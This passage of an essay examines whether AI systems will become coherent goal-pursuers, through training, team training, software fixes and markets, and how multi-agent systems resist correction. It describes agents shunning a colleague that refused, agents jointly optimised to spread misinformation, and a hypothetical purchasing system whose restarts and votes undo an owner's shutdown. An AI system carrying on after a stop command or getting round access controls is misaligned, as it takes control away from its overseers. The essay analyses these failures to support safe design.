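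The reply depends partly on how well AI teams coordinate, and the evidence is mixed. Teams of agents lose information and misunderstand one another much as departments do, but newer models have settled many of their conflicts. An AI team may also lack a safeguard that corporations have, which is that a company planning something terrible needs help from employees who might refuse. In Shen and colleagues' AI consultancies, the other agents stopped emailing any agent that refused and carried on without it.

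*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* objects to the comparison with corporations. The governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company, and the greatest risks should come from the most powerful organizations. Incoherence also does not necessarily make an organization safe, since a government whose ministries work against one another can still start a war.

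Grace's argument is therefore weak evidence that powerful AI will be harmless, but it shows that a system can act on the world at great scale without maximizing any single utility function. Whether AI systems will come closer to maximizing one depends on what penalizes their inconsistencies. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the pressure toward coherence acts on models and how much acts on the systems around them, so most of what follows is inferred from how developers train, repair and sell these systems.

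### Training one model on whole tasks

Pressure acts most directly on the model when developers let it complete a whole task, score the result and adjust the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. An agent that undoes its own work halfway through will probably score lower. Commenters on RobertM's post argue that AI companies will keep pushing models toward coherence because they want agents that can pursue a goal through long, complicated projects.

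But a score penalizes only the contradictions within a single task. Suppose developers train a model to do the jobs of both machine-hours departments, selling hours in one task and buying them in another. The model can sell at $45 and buy at $55 and do well in each task, because both prices are within the departments' limits. If a single task includes both trades and is scored by the money left at the end, the model loses $10 on each hour it sells and buys back, and training will discourage this.

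The model's own choices have to become more coherent in the second case, at least in tasks like the ones it trained on. The model could avoid the loss with a rule, such as never buying back an hour for more than it received, so its choices don't have to fit a single utility function. Grace imagines a household robot made of a huge number of simple rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move North." It might tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to make houses tidy, and nothing in it would push it to become more coherent.

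Sohl-Dickstein gives two further reasons why training for an objective doesn't automatically produce a coherent agent. People use models for many tasks outside their training, where it may be unclear what objective the model is pursuing, if any. The training objective also tends to shift, because the usual methods learn partly from out-of-date attempts and from several models that change together. An agent might therefore be very consistent when it writes software, which it was trained on heavily, and inconsistent when it advises a bank.

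### Training a team together

Developers can also train several agents together and give them one shared score for their joint result. This penalizes contradictions between agents, which training each one separately would miss. If a selling agent and a buying agent share a score, both lose points whenever the buyer pays more to buy back an item than the seller sold it for. Training could remove the loss by making the seller ask for more, making the buyer offer less, or teaching the two to exchange messages before they trade.

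None of these solutions requires each agent to have coherent preferences. The agents could even develop opposite errors that cancel out, like those of the sales and factory managers, and still receive a perfect score. The errors would reappear if the owner moved one of the agents to another team. A developer who tested only the original team would have no reason to suspect them.

The distinction between the model and the system becomes less clear if all the agents are copies of one model. Joint training then changes every copy, so the same model has to learn both jobs. It could still learn to exaggerate when assigned to sales and to make cuts when assigned to the factory. The team would then be coherent even though the model behaved in contradictory ways depending on its role.

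Joint training also improves a team only at what the score measures. The news program that ranked false stories first would score badly if the developers penalized false stories. But if they counted only views, training could make the agents very good at working together to spread misinformation.

### Repairing the surrounding software

Many companies that use AI agents don't train the models. When the agents contradict one another, these companies can change the instructions, add a shared record, require a second opinion or replace a judgment with a fixed rule. A company could solve the machine-hours problem by having a program reject any trade that conflicts with one internal price. Both agents might keep proposing the same trades, but the company would stop losing money.

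This kind of pressure changes the system around the model, not the model itself. It may also produce the quickest fix, since an engineer can add a check in an afternoon, while retraining a large model takes much longer and can change behavior that worked well. Averaging several answers and repeating instructions before a decision also change only the system.

Like an auditor, an engineer can fix only the contradictions she notices, and fixing one may leave others. Grace describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The agent notices a conflict in how it values oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. Its preferences still form a cycle, because it now values bananas, oranges and pears equally but prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples. An engineer who adjusts one rule at a time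 could likewise keep moving a contradiction from one part of a system to another.

A repair to the software may eventually change the model too. Developers often train new models on examples of good work, which could include the decisions of a system with many checks. The new model might then learn to make consistent decisions without those checks. Similarly, a person who follows a sensible procedure for years can make it a habit.

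### What customers pay for

Customers judge a product by its results, its price and how much trouble it causes. If two bookkeeping services record the same invoice correctly every time, a customer has no reason to care that one uses a very consistent model and the other uses an erratic model with three checks. Competition puts pressure on the output, and each company decides whether to respond by training the model or by changing the software around it.

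A reader of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* expected less coherent AI systems to struggle in training and in the market. This is plausible where customers can see the inconsistency and it hurts them. But an insurer's customers see only their own quote, and wasteful firms can survive for years even in markets with much better information. Some customers also want variety. One of RobertM's commenters uses AI for creative writing and would find a perfectly consistent model largely useless.

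Even businesses may not want fully coherent AI. Grace points out that employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules to people who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. An AI that maximized a company's sales might annoy the company's customers or break the law if its instructions left something out. She therefore expects the market to favor systems that achieve much of what their users want without too many side effects. She adds that these systems may still pursue goals more forcefully than is good for society, because people other than the users bear some of the harm.

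As a result, the product could behave predictably even though its model has no stable preferences. Of these four kinds of pressure, only training on whole tasks acts directly on a single model's choices, and only in the situations those tasks cover.

### Correcting a coherent system

A system can resist correction even if none of its agents has any preference about being shut down. One reason to expect an AI to resist correction is that a coherent agent would want to protect its goals. That reason may not apply to a model inside a coherent system, because the model doesn't have to be coherent itself.

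Suppose a company uses several AI agents to buy parts. To keep the service running, the engineers have added a program that restarts any agent that stops responding and gives it its predecessor's notes. The owner shuts down one agent for paying a supplier too much. A minute later the program restarts the agent, which reads in the notes that it should use the same supplier. Meanwhile, a second agent sees that stocks are low and places the order itself.

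No agent tried to avoid the shutdown or deceive the owner. But if we judge the system as a whole by its decisions, as we judge a firm, it prefers to keep buying from that supplier. The engineers designed it to recover from faults, and it treats the owner's correction as another fault. Companies can behave the same way when a new chief executive cancels a project and the department continues it under another name.

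Other repairs can also make a system harder to correct. If five agents vote on each purchase and the owner corrects only two of them, the other three can still outvote them. A shared record helps agents remember a correction, but it can also preserve the instruction the owner wanted to remove. The more reliably a system pursues its purpose when individual agents fail, the more carefully its designers must ensure that an authorized person can stop it.

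A company should therefore test whether it can correct the whole system, even if each model accepts correction when tested alone. In the example, a proper stop command would halt all the agents, switch off the restart program, cancel pending orders and remove the mistaken instruction from the notes. Thorstad describes a demanding definition of corrigibility that requires an agent to help keep such safeguards working, but in a team of agents, the software has to do much of that work.

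The software around a model can also make the whole system easier to correct than the model itself. An owner can shut down an agent that would rather keep running if the owner controls a separate program that manages the agent's access to computers. This protection works only while the agent can't get around it, which is harder to guarantee as models become more capable.

Inconsistent models pose a different danger, because they may accept a correction on one occasion and ignore it on another. Suppose each agent obeys an instruction to stop 99% of the time, and the failures are independent. The chance that all 50 agents in a team stop is then only about 60% (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). The agents that carry on need not be pursuing goals of their own. A switch that cuts off all 50 at once doesn't depend on their cooperation.
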